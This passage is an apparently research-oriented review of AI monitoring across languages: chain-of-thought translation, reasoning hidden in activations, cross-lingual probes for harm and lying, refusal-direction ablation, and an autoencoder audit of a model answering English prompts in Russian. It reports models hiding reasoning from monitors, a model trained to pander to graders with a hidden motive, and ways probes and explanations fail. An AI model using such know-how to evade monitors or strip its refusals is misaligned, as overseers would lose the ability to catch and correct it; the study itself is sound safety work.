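If a monitor works best in English, the obvious remedy is to translate the chain of thought into English first. The best available evidence concerns toxic comments. *Translate, then Detect* (Meta, 2025) compared classifying comments in their original language with classifying their English translations. It measured the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

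Translating comments before classifying them worked better than classifying them in the original language for 13 of 16 languages when no classifier trained on closely matching data was available. The researchers picked the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, which favours translation because it offers more combinations to pick from. But translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages when they used a single multilingual classifier. Against classifiers trained on the same kind of comments in the same language, translation did better in only three of seven cases. A company with plenty of labelled Russian examples may therefore do better to train a Russian monitor.

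Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation systems, so it tends to help least where native monitors are likely to be weakest. Russian had the most web text of the languages tested, with 605 million documents in the collection the researchers used to measure this.

Some of the translators also refused to translate toxic text. A monitoring system that ignored refusals would miss the passages it was meant to detect, so it should send refused passages to a person. Further training on translation made one model refuse less often, but could also lower detection accuracy in low-resource languages.

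It is unclear how far these results apply to chains of thought. An insult is often still recognisable after a clumsy translation, but a translation of «Отвечу, как учитель» ("I'll answer like the teacher") also has to preserve the sentence's connection with a remark earlier in the prompt. A sensible test would be to plant hints in prompts, collect the Russian chains of thought that acknowledge them, and compare how many a monitor catches in the original and in translation.

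### Reasoning with no words to translate

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists a drift away from legible English and a shift towards reasoning in activations as separate threats to monitoring. Overseers can have a chain of thought translated if it is in Russian or a mixture of Russian and English. The second threat is much more serious for them because reasoning that stays in the activations leaves no text to translate.

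Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems and had them answer without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the study behind these figures, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. If a model can solve a problem that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything down, its chain of thought on an easier problem may leave out most of the reasoning that mattered, whatever language it is written in.

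AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the test doesn't show how often they omit things in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses the same two abilities, reasoning without a chain of thought and controlling what goes into one, as rough indicators of monitorability. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning can increase control over its content. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. A year earlier, their colleagues had found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did little harm to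 monitorability.

Recurrent depth is one of the architectural changes. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, so a long computation has to go through written tokens. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through some of the same layers several times, which allows more steps between one written token and the next. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that Astra makes limited use of the technique. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, and was more worried about what would happen if OpenAI took the technique further. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the reporting. The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models,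 but that it didn't intend this and that the model's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer.

A chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring a looped language model, which runs its layers repeatedly. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested such models on eight tasks. In stress tests of monitorability, more passes through the layers made the models less monitorable on some logic, science and engineering tasks, while other tasks showed weaker or different effects. Task difficulty and response length didn't fully explain the decline.

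Hidden reasoning may be especially attractive for the languages in which written reasoning works worst. *Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?* (2026) compares a model trained to write out its steps with one trained using CODI, which keeps the intermediate steps in activations. After training on English alone, the CODI model did worse on English word problems (46 per cent correct against 55) and better on English common-sense questions (71 against 63). In low-resource languages it did better on both. These are small experimental models, but developers do have an incentive to use such methods. A developer who adopted one to improve a model's answers in Urdu would also remove the Urdu text that an overseer could have had translated.

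## Whether detectors built on English activations work in other languages

When reasoning stays in a model's activations, an overseer can still train a detector on the activations themselves. Developers usually have far more labelled examples in English than in Russian, so they would like to train a detector once, in English, and use it everywhere. Since models share so many features between languages, this sounds reasonable, but it depends on four premises:

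1. In English, the model's activations differ between, say, lies and honest answers, and a simple classifier can find the difference.
2. The classifier picks up lying itself, rather than something else about the English examples, such as their wording or length.
3. In Russian, lying changes the activations in the same direction as in English.
4. The change is about as large in Russian, so the threshold that separates lies from honest answers in English still does so.

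The evidence on shared features mainly supports the third premise. A detector can still fail because of the second or the fourth.

### Probes and directions

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant so that p is high for lies and low for honest answers. The detector then flags any answer whose p is above a chosen threshold.

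A simpler method only needs averages. For harmful requests, it is

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

The result r is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activation h lies along r, (h · r) ÷ |r|, where |r| is the length of r. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one such direction, known as the refusal direction, from a model's activations largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests.

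To compare languages, they calculate r separately in each. The share of the English direction that another language L retains is

(r_English · r_L) ÷ (r_English · r_English).

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle, and is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

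Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mean activations are these:

| Language | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | r | Share retained | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 0) | 100% | 1 |
| Russian | (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (3, 1) | 75% | 0.95 |
| A low-resource language | (1, 7) | (1.3, 9) | (0.3, 2) | 7.5% | 0.15 |

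For Russian, the share is (4 × 3 + 0 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 + 0 × 0), or 12 ÷ 16. The English direction runs along the first number, so a prompt's score is its first number. A natural threshold is 3, halfway between the English means. The average harmful Russian prompt scores 4 and the average harmless one scores 1. These fall on either side of the threshold, so the English detector works in Russian even though the Russian direction points slightly away from the English one.

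In the low-resource language, the average harmful prompt scores only 1.3, and the detector misses it. But the scores may still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If every prompt's score is within 0.1 of its group's mean, harmful prompts score at least 1.2 and harmless ones at most 1.1, so a threshold of 1.15 would separate them perfectly.

### What an AUC of 1.0 means

Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest answers wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging an answer changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. If three lies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three honest answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.89.

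AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can be 1.0 in the low-resource language above even though the English threshold catches nothing. A threshold can also fail when the prompts change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes for harmful requests that kept a similar AUC on models derived from the one they were trained on, although the direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another, and on an independent dataset the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

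### One refusal direction for many languages

The best evidence that Russian and English share a refusal direction comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages, including Russian, and calculated a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in a given language. They then removed that direction from the models' activations and counted how often the models complied with 572 other harmful prompts.

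With their activations intact, the models rarely complied with harmful prompts in Russian: 2.6 per cent of the time for Gemma 2, 3.8 for Llama 3.1 and 9.6 for Qwen2.5, which had the same rate in English. Removing the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language. Removing a direction calculated from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to close to or above 90 per cent in all the languages the researchers call safety-aligned, meaning those in which the intact models reliably refused. The Russian direction also transferred well. The exception was Yoruba, whose direction had little effect in most other languages. The models had complied with 57 to 83 per cent of harmful prompts in Yoruba even with their activations intact.

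These experiments are more convincing than a similarity score because a direction found in English changed what the models did in Russian. However, a direction can control refusal without being a good detector of harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues used a silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, to measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separate. Qwen2.5 scored 0.24 in Russian and 0.39 in English, and Gemma 2 scored 0.29 in Russian and 0.31 in English. They attribute the harmful requests that get through in other languages to this weaker separation. But the score is a poor guide to safety, because Qwen2.5 scored higher in Yoruba (0.29) than in Russian and still complied with 74 per cent of harmful Yoruba prompts.

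Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three more languages written in Cyrillic. The model complied with 25 per cent of harmful prompts in Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, 88 per cent in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, and removing it raised compliance in English from 5 to 93 per cent. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English, which was then 6 per cent. In Bashkir, removing it lowered compliance from 88 to 72 per cent, although removing a refusal direction should raise compliance.

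At layer 30, which Ivanova used for all the languages, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The two were most similar at around layers 35 to 40. A detector that reads only the best layer for English could therefore miss a signal that is present in later layers. The result comes from one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than native knowledge of the three target languages.

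### A lie detector that works in Russian

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested a lie detector across languages on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The model answered questions about capital cities either honestly or in a role-play that told it to give a wrong answer. Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral English prompts, then trained a probe on those 48 numbers to separate lies from honest answers. A probe trained only on English had an AUC of 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

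The instructions to lie made the deceptive prompts longer, so Nyoma padded the honest ones with filler until the lengths matched. The AUC stayed at 1.0, which rules out length as the explanation. But only the honest prompts contained filler, so the probe could have used it to tell the two sets apart.

The shared role-play is a more serious problem. Every lie followed an instruction to play a game of fiction, and no honest answer did. The probe may have detected fiction rather than lying, and a Russian translation of the instruction would also convey fiction. This is more plausible because when Nyoma added the lie direction to the activations during honest answers, the model wrote fanciful text, such as "Snowfall" for Everest, rather than believable falsehoods. In a different set-up, the model had to bluff to win a game, and the probe had an average AUC of 0.87 after learning from the other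 kind of lie in the same model family. That is good evidence that the probe detects more than one template, but the test did not cross languages.

The study has a single author, and its results across languages come from one model and one narrow kind of fact. They show that something about an instructed lie looks the same in English and Russian, but not that the detector would catch a lie the model wasn't told to tell.

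Lie detectors often miss spontaneous lies even in English. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an overall AUC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. It separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. But at the threshold used in practice, it flagged only 9 per cent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 per cent of the larger model's, though these lies were subtle.

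Detectors can also miss sycophancy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind mostly worked on the others, but their AUC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, as it would if it answered «Дунай» ("the Danube") because a teacher said so. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, worked on all of them, so the failure came from the choice of training examples. If a detector misses sycophancy in English, an overseer would learn little about the effect of language by testing it in Russian.

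### Under 10 per cent in four African languages

The strongest evidence against transfer comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using questions that a model should refuse to answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions and also rewrote them to fit local culture and idiom. The researchers then calculated how much of the English refusal direction each language retained at layer 16:

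| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

These figures are for the literal translations. A negative share means harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction. Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10 per cent. The Swahili and English directions were related, with a cosine similarity of 0.46, but the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was only about 60 per cent as large in Swahili as in English.

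Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety training in English does not reliably transfer to these languages. But they have no well-resourced language for comparison, so it is hard to judge how low 10 per cent is. They say that no suitable control language, meaning one with moderate resources and safety training, exists for models of this size. Even so, the same calculation for Russian, with the same models and prompts, would at least have shown what successful transfer looks like on this measure.

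A small retained share also doesn't prove that a detector fails, as the two-number example showed. In Mistral, an English-trained probe gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high probabilities of being unsafe, although the Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one. Ying and colleagues similarly found that cosine similarity explained only 56 per cent of the variation in how well their probes transferred between datasets, while a version that gave more weight to the directions in which activations vary most explained 98 per cent. Their datasets differed in the kind of truth rather than in language, but the same mathematics applies.

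### Easy prompts and hard ones

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reached a much more hopeful conclusion with some of the same languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They calculated a single harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages, including Russian, and used it to score prompts in 13 others. The AUC was well above chance in every language and above 0.85 in most, even where the models seldom refused.

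Negative shares are hard to reconcile with this, because if harmful Amharic prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, the AUC should usually be near or below 0.5. Both studies tested Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5 at neighbouring layers, so the discrepancy most likely comes from the prompts. Aziz and colleagues compared blatantly harmful requests with ordinary instructions, which differ in topic, wording and length, so a probe could separate many of them without detecting harm.

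Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this explanation. They trained probes on English alone and applied them to nine other languages, first with easy prompts like those and then with prompts from XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe requests resemble each other. (A question about killing a computer process, for instance, sounds like one about killing a person.) These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

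| Language | AUC, easy prompts | AUC, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. An English-trained probe can therefore look nearly perfect in Amharic and still be little better than guessing on the prompts that matter. The probe worked almost as well in French and Spanish as in English. Russian wasn't tested, but it is also high-resource by the measure Aziz and colleagues use, so it would be surprising if it behaved like Amharic.

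Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had translations of similar quality, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Tokenization may explain part of it, since Qwen2.5 used about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. But Hindi and Amharic both used about five, and the AUC fell far less in Hindi than in Amharic. Balani and Panda always read the layer that worked best in English, so some of the loss could come from signals being in other layers, as in Bashkir. Their paper describes the harmful XSTest prompts as safe requests in one place, presumably by mistake, so the labels need checking before anyone relies on the exact figures.

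### Present but not connected

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Aziz and colleagues found that refusal of harmful prompts fell from 88 per cent in high-resource languages to 44 per cent in low-resource ones, while the detectors' AUCs fell much less. The models refused 86 to 94 per cent of harmful prompts in Russian, within six percentage points of their refusal rates in English.

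Part of the gap came from the threshold. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along the shared direction, so fewer reached the range in which models refuse. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold for the detector.

In Qwen2.5, detecting harmful Amharic prompts was not enough to make the model refuse them. The model originally refused only 4 per cent of these prompts. After researchers adjusted their classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, it recognised 84 per cent of the harmful prompts, and they strengthened the model's harmfulness signal whenever it did. Even so, 52 per cent of all the harmful prompts were recognised but not refused. The classifier succeeded partly because the prompts were easy to classify, but it had evidently found information that the model was not using to refuse.

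If a concept is present in a language but not connected to refusal, the model is unsafe in that language, and a detector is especially useful because it can catch what the model fails to refuse. If the concept is missing, changing the detector's threshold won't help. The model's refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these two failures. An overseer who can read a direction can't necessarily use it to control the model. In eight attempts, subtracting Nyoma's lie direction never made the model tell the truth.

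Oppong and colleagues also think the models understand the harmful requests but fail to pass them on to their safety mechanisms. They point out that literal and culturally adapted questions shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. This shows that the model treated the two versions alike, but not that it recognised either as harmful. Better evidence is that Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili, since it must have understood the request to do so.

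### What separates the cases

Resource level, or how much text is available in a language, fits the results best. English-based detectors and directions work well in every high-resource language tested and become unreliable in low-resource ones. But the results for Belarusian, which has much less text than Russian, were largely like those for English, perhaps because what a model learns from Russian text also applies to Belarusian. The alphabet alone can't explain this, because Tajik and Bashkir also use Cyrillic and did not show the same result.

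Cultural phrasing seems to matter less. In the African languages, rewriting the questions changed the retained share by at most about three percentage points, but the share was already so small that rewriting had little signal to remove. Rewriting could have a larger effect in Russian, where an English-trained detector might recognise a plain request but miss one that relied on slang or allusion.

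Model size may matter a great deal, but the evidence for this is about models' behaviour, not their activations. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how many of models' harmless answers were refusals. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share was 70 per cent in English but only 23 to 61 per cent in six other languages, where the models more often failed to produce a usable answer. In models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and in closed commercial models, refusal was the most common harmless answer in every language. Larger models may therefore connect harmfulness to refusal in more languages, and English-trained detectors might transfer better in them too. The studies of transfer between languages described here did not test this, because they all used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

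The evidence so far can't show whether transfer depends on the property being detected. The lie detector worked in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, while the refusal direction largely failed in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The two sets of languages don't overlap, so the difference could be due to the property, the language or both. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) studies detectors for different kinds of deception only in English and leaves transfer to other languages as an open question.

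### A test that would tell

A useful test would apply the same English-trained detectors for harmfulness and lying to one large model in English, Russian, Belarusian, Swahili and Amharic. Native speakers would write the prompts, including harmless ones that sound harmful. Some lies would be spontaneous, and some role-plays would call for true answers, so that a detector that responds to fiction instead of lying would fail.

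The researchers would also train a second probe on examples in each target language and compare the two. If the Amharic probe worked at some layer where the English one failed, the concept would be present in Amharic but in a different direction. If both failed at every layer, the concept would probably be absent, or present only in a form that a linear probe couldn't find. If the English probe had a high AUC but missed most cases at its English threshold, a few examples in the target language might be enough to correct the threshold.

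A baseline that uses only words would show how much of a probe's success comes from surface clues. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains such a baseline on the same examples as the probe and tests both on the same new examples. Probes trained on number comparisons had an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the baseline scored 0.49. Between English and Russian, a word-based baseline would fail simply because the words are different. Translating the Russian prompts into English for the baseline would be fairer. If the baseline then matched the probe, the probe's success in Russian would be weak evidence that it had detected anything deeper than the wording.

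The test should also vary the language the model reasons in. The detectors described here read activations at the end of a prompt or during a short answer, not during a long chain of thought. Many reasoning models read a Russian question and then reason in English, so a probe that reads activations during the reasoning might hardly need to transfer between languages. It would need to transfer if the same model reasoned in Russian. An overseer who tested the probe only on Russian prompts, without checking the language of the reasoning, could easily conclude that it works on Russian reasoning when it had only been tested on English reasoning.

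## A case in which a model answered English prompts in Russian

Early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, sometimes answered entirely English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. For Anthropic's auditors, this problem was less well defined than the kind a probe can address, because a probe can find only a property that somebody has thought to look for. Training that rewards only correct answers would not explain a switch to Russian, because it can pull a model towards its strongest language, which is usually English.

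Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives one of the prompts, a message from someone drinking vodka at three in the morning and having thoughts of suicide while their mother sleeps in the next room. The checkpoint replied in Russian. This could have caused harm because a person in that state might not have been able to read the reply.

### From an activation to text and back

The auditors' main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. The system card calls it by an earlier name, activation oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the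 activation reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.

Call the activation h, the explanation z and the reconstruction AR(z). Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction,

L = average of |h − AR(z)|²,

after scaling every activation to a length of one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls.

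Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Guessing the mean every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose, with two invented numbers instead of thousands, that h is (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. If the error averages 0.08 and the squared distance from the mean averages 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4, or 0.8. Anthropic's finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

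These formulas don't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbalizer wrote garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first fine-tune both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which reads a text and guesses what a language model would be thinking at the point where the text stops. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, they then penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point.

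### "Russian" before "vodka"

The explanation of Claude's activation at "next", the sixth word of the message, included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". At the tenth word, "sitting", the explanation was that it "signals a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian". The obvious clue in the message, "vodka", is the thirteenth word. Claude processes text from left to right, so neither activation can contain anything about the vodka.

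The auditors also checked this with a sparse autoencoder, the feature-finding tool described earlier, which they had trained on the model's activations. One of its features stood for Russia, mainly promoting words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", and it too became active at "next". A sparse autoencoder doesn't write sentences, so it can't embellish a story as the verbalizer can. The agreement between the two makes it much more likely that the model was representing something Russian at that point.

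The check was also useful because the auditors had trained the verbalizer on an early snapshot of the model and applied it to later ones. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, but that reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model they tried.

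Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian, so the obvious clue, "vodka", wasn't necessary.

This doesn't prove that the early representation of Russian caused the Russian reply. A direct test would be to remove the representation and check whether the model answered in English. The researchers describe no such test for the language switch, but they did something similar for a rhyming poem. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and related words to match) in an explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

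### From five transcripts to the training data

The auditors then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They ran the verbalizer along each transcript and searched its explanations for language names. In all five, the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This shows that the verbalizer was not naming foreign languages at random. But because the model switched languages in all five, the transcripts can't show how often it formed a similar guess about a user and still answered in English.

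Because these guesses appeared so early and on so little evidence, the auditors suspected a fault in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies untranslated. In an invented example, the prompt "Which river is longer, the Volga or the Danube?" would be paired with the reply «Волга длиннее» ("The Volga is longer").

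Training on such pairs would reward the model for working out which language the user originally wrote in. The only evidence would be clues in the English text, such as slightly unnatural phrasing or a topic more common among Russian speakers. A model that learned this well would detect faint signs of translation and give them far too much weight, much as the explanations suggested.

The auditors later found training data that matched their description. The February system card doesn't mention this cause, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it in their May paper.

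The discovery strongly supports the diagnosis because anyone can see a mismatch between an English prompt and a Russian reply without trusting the verbalizer. How much of the switching the data caused is still uncertain. Retraining the model without the mismatched examples would settle this, but neither account describes such a test.

The auditors may not have needed such an elaborate tool, since an ordinary language detector could have found the mismatched pairs if someone had thought to run it on the training data. The verbalizer provided a hypothesis specific enough to suggest that search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a tool that answers questions would have been less helpful because the auditors would have had to guess the right question. Asking whether the user seemed Russian could also have biased the tool toward answering yes. This is a good argument for using unprompted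 explanations to generate hypotheses, though it doesn't make the explanations more accurate.

### Translating the explanations into French

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. For example, the order of the paragraphs or an odd choice of synonym might carry information that no human reader would notice. The explanation would look like ordinary English, but the reconstruction would be accurate for reasons unrelated to what the explanation appears to mean.

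Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by altering the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. They paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow over training. (Summarising the explanations in two or three sentences did more damage, but a summary also leaves out information.)

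The French test is good evidence against a code based on English wording, since translation replaces nearly every word. The test also depends on how well the reconstructor handles French, so a sharp drop in FVE could have come from either a broken code or weak French. The drop was small, which suggests that the reconstructor turns French and English descriptions into similar activations, as one would expect from a model that shares many features between languages.

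A code based on meaning could survive translation, however. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves a general version of this point. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "Spanish" where it should write "Russian", and the reverse, while the reconstructor undid the swap. If σ is the swap and σ⁻¹ undoes it, then

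AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z),

so every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before. A human reader would be wrong every time, and translating "Spanish" as "espagnol" wouldn't reveal the problem. No reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out. The audit itself can rule it out for the names of languages, because the language in the explanations matched the language of the reply in five different cases.

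Such codes arise in small experiments. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained toy autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose true contents were known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer made false statements that its reconstructor relied on. Changing one of these statements affected that reconstructor's output in 53 to 89 per cent of cases, but affected a separately trained reconstructor's output in only 8 to 23 per cent.

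Denamganaï tried a similar exchange on two autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found no sign of a private code in the one for Qwen2.5. The result for Gemma 3 was mixed. Gemma's reconstructor was better than Qwen's at using Gemma's explanations to recognise true descriptions of a conversation in their original wording, but worse once the descriptions were paraphrased. Private codes are therefore a real possibility, but they don't seem to be the main reason explanations mislead people.

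### Invented details

A more common problem is confabulation, in which the verbalizer's explanation includes false details. In the audit, for example, the explanation got the theme right but described the text as opening with Russian, when every word of it was English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this typical. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation. Both recurrence and independent evidence support the Russian hypothesis.

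In a later study of open models, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked explanations from four of Anthropic's released autoencoders against the source text. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The explanations still carried a great deal of information, much of it in false statements. A second model given only the explanation could pick the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

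The first figure probably overstates the problem for auditors. A claim that the user is a Russian speaker would count as unsupported if that wasn't in the text, even if the model had inferred it. But many of the unsupported claims are plainly errors. When one text included a singer's real name, the explanation contained three different names, all wrong.

Better reconstruction doesn't solve the problem either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards explanations for narrowing down the range of possible activations instead of for reproducing a single one. It limited these increases and kept most of the gain in useful information, but it doesn't directly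 reward explanations for being true.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is built into the method, because a text can contain enough to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Denamganaï's main experiment supports them. A language model acting as the monitor had to pick a true description of a conversation from a line-up that also contained up to eight false ones, each with one or two details changed. The score was

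gain = (AUC − floor) ÷ (1 − floor),

where the floor is the AUC when the monitor reads an explanation from an unrelated conversation. For Qwen2.5, the AUC was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of 12 per cent. For Gemma 3 the gain was about 25 per cent. A monitor that read the conversation itself gained nearly 100 per cent. When the false descriptions came from other conversations, the explanations were much more useful, with an AUC of 0.86 for Qwen2.5.

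An auditor could therefore use an explanation to learn that a conversation was about rivers, but shouldn't trust it on whether the user had asked about the Volga or the Danube. English explanations would still be convenient for an auditor who can't read Russian. But Denamganaï's conversations and the audit's prompts were all in English, so neither shows how reliable the explanations are when the model is reading Russian.

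### Reasoning that a model does not write down

The Russian replies were plainly visible, and there is no sign that the model was trying to hide its guess about the user. The case is an example of a mistaken inference about language, and it provides little evidence about whether the tool would expose a model that concealed its reasoning.

Other tests come closer to that. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor investigated the version of Claude, mentioned earlier, that researchers had trained to pander to automated graders. The auditor had no access to the training data. It found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and under 3 per cent without it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The word appeared in the explanations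 at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions examined. A forum post, *NLAs read thoughts beyond the J-space*, reports an experiment in which a concept was added to a model's activations while the model read neutral text. The verbalizer named the concept 46 per cent of the time, and never when nothing had been added. To produce the secret word or the added concept, the verbalizer must have used more than the visible text.

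The method did much worse at detecting why a model gave an answer. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and ran each question again without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A probe could detect this from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Monitors that read the explanations gained at most 8 per cent on Qwen2.5. A probe would have been the better tool for detecting that kind of hidden influence, but only if someone had anticipated the influence and trained a probe for it.

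## What a behavioural audit in one language shows about another

An auditor who can't read a model's activations, or doesn't trust an explanation of them, can still send the model prompts and judge its replies. If the model does well in English, the auditor would like to conclude that it treats Russian users equally well. That conclusion depends on behavioural consistency across languages, which means that the model responds equivalently to a request and its faithful translation.

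### When a different answer is the right one

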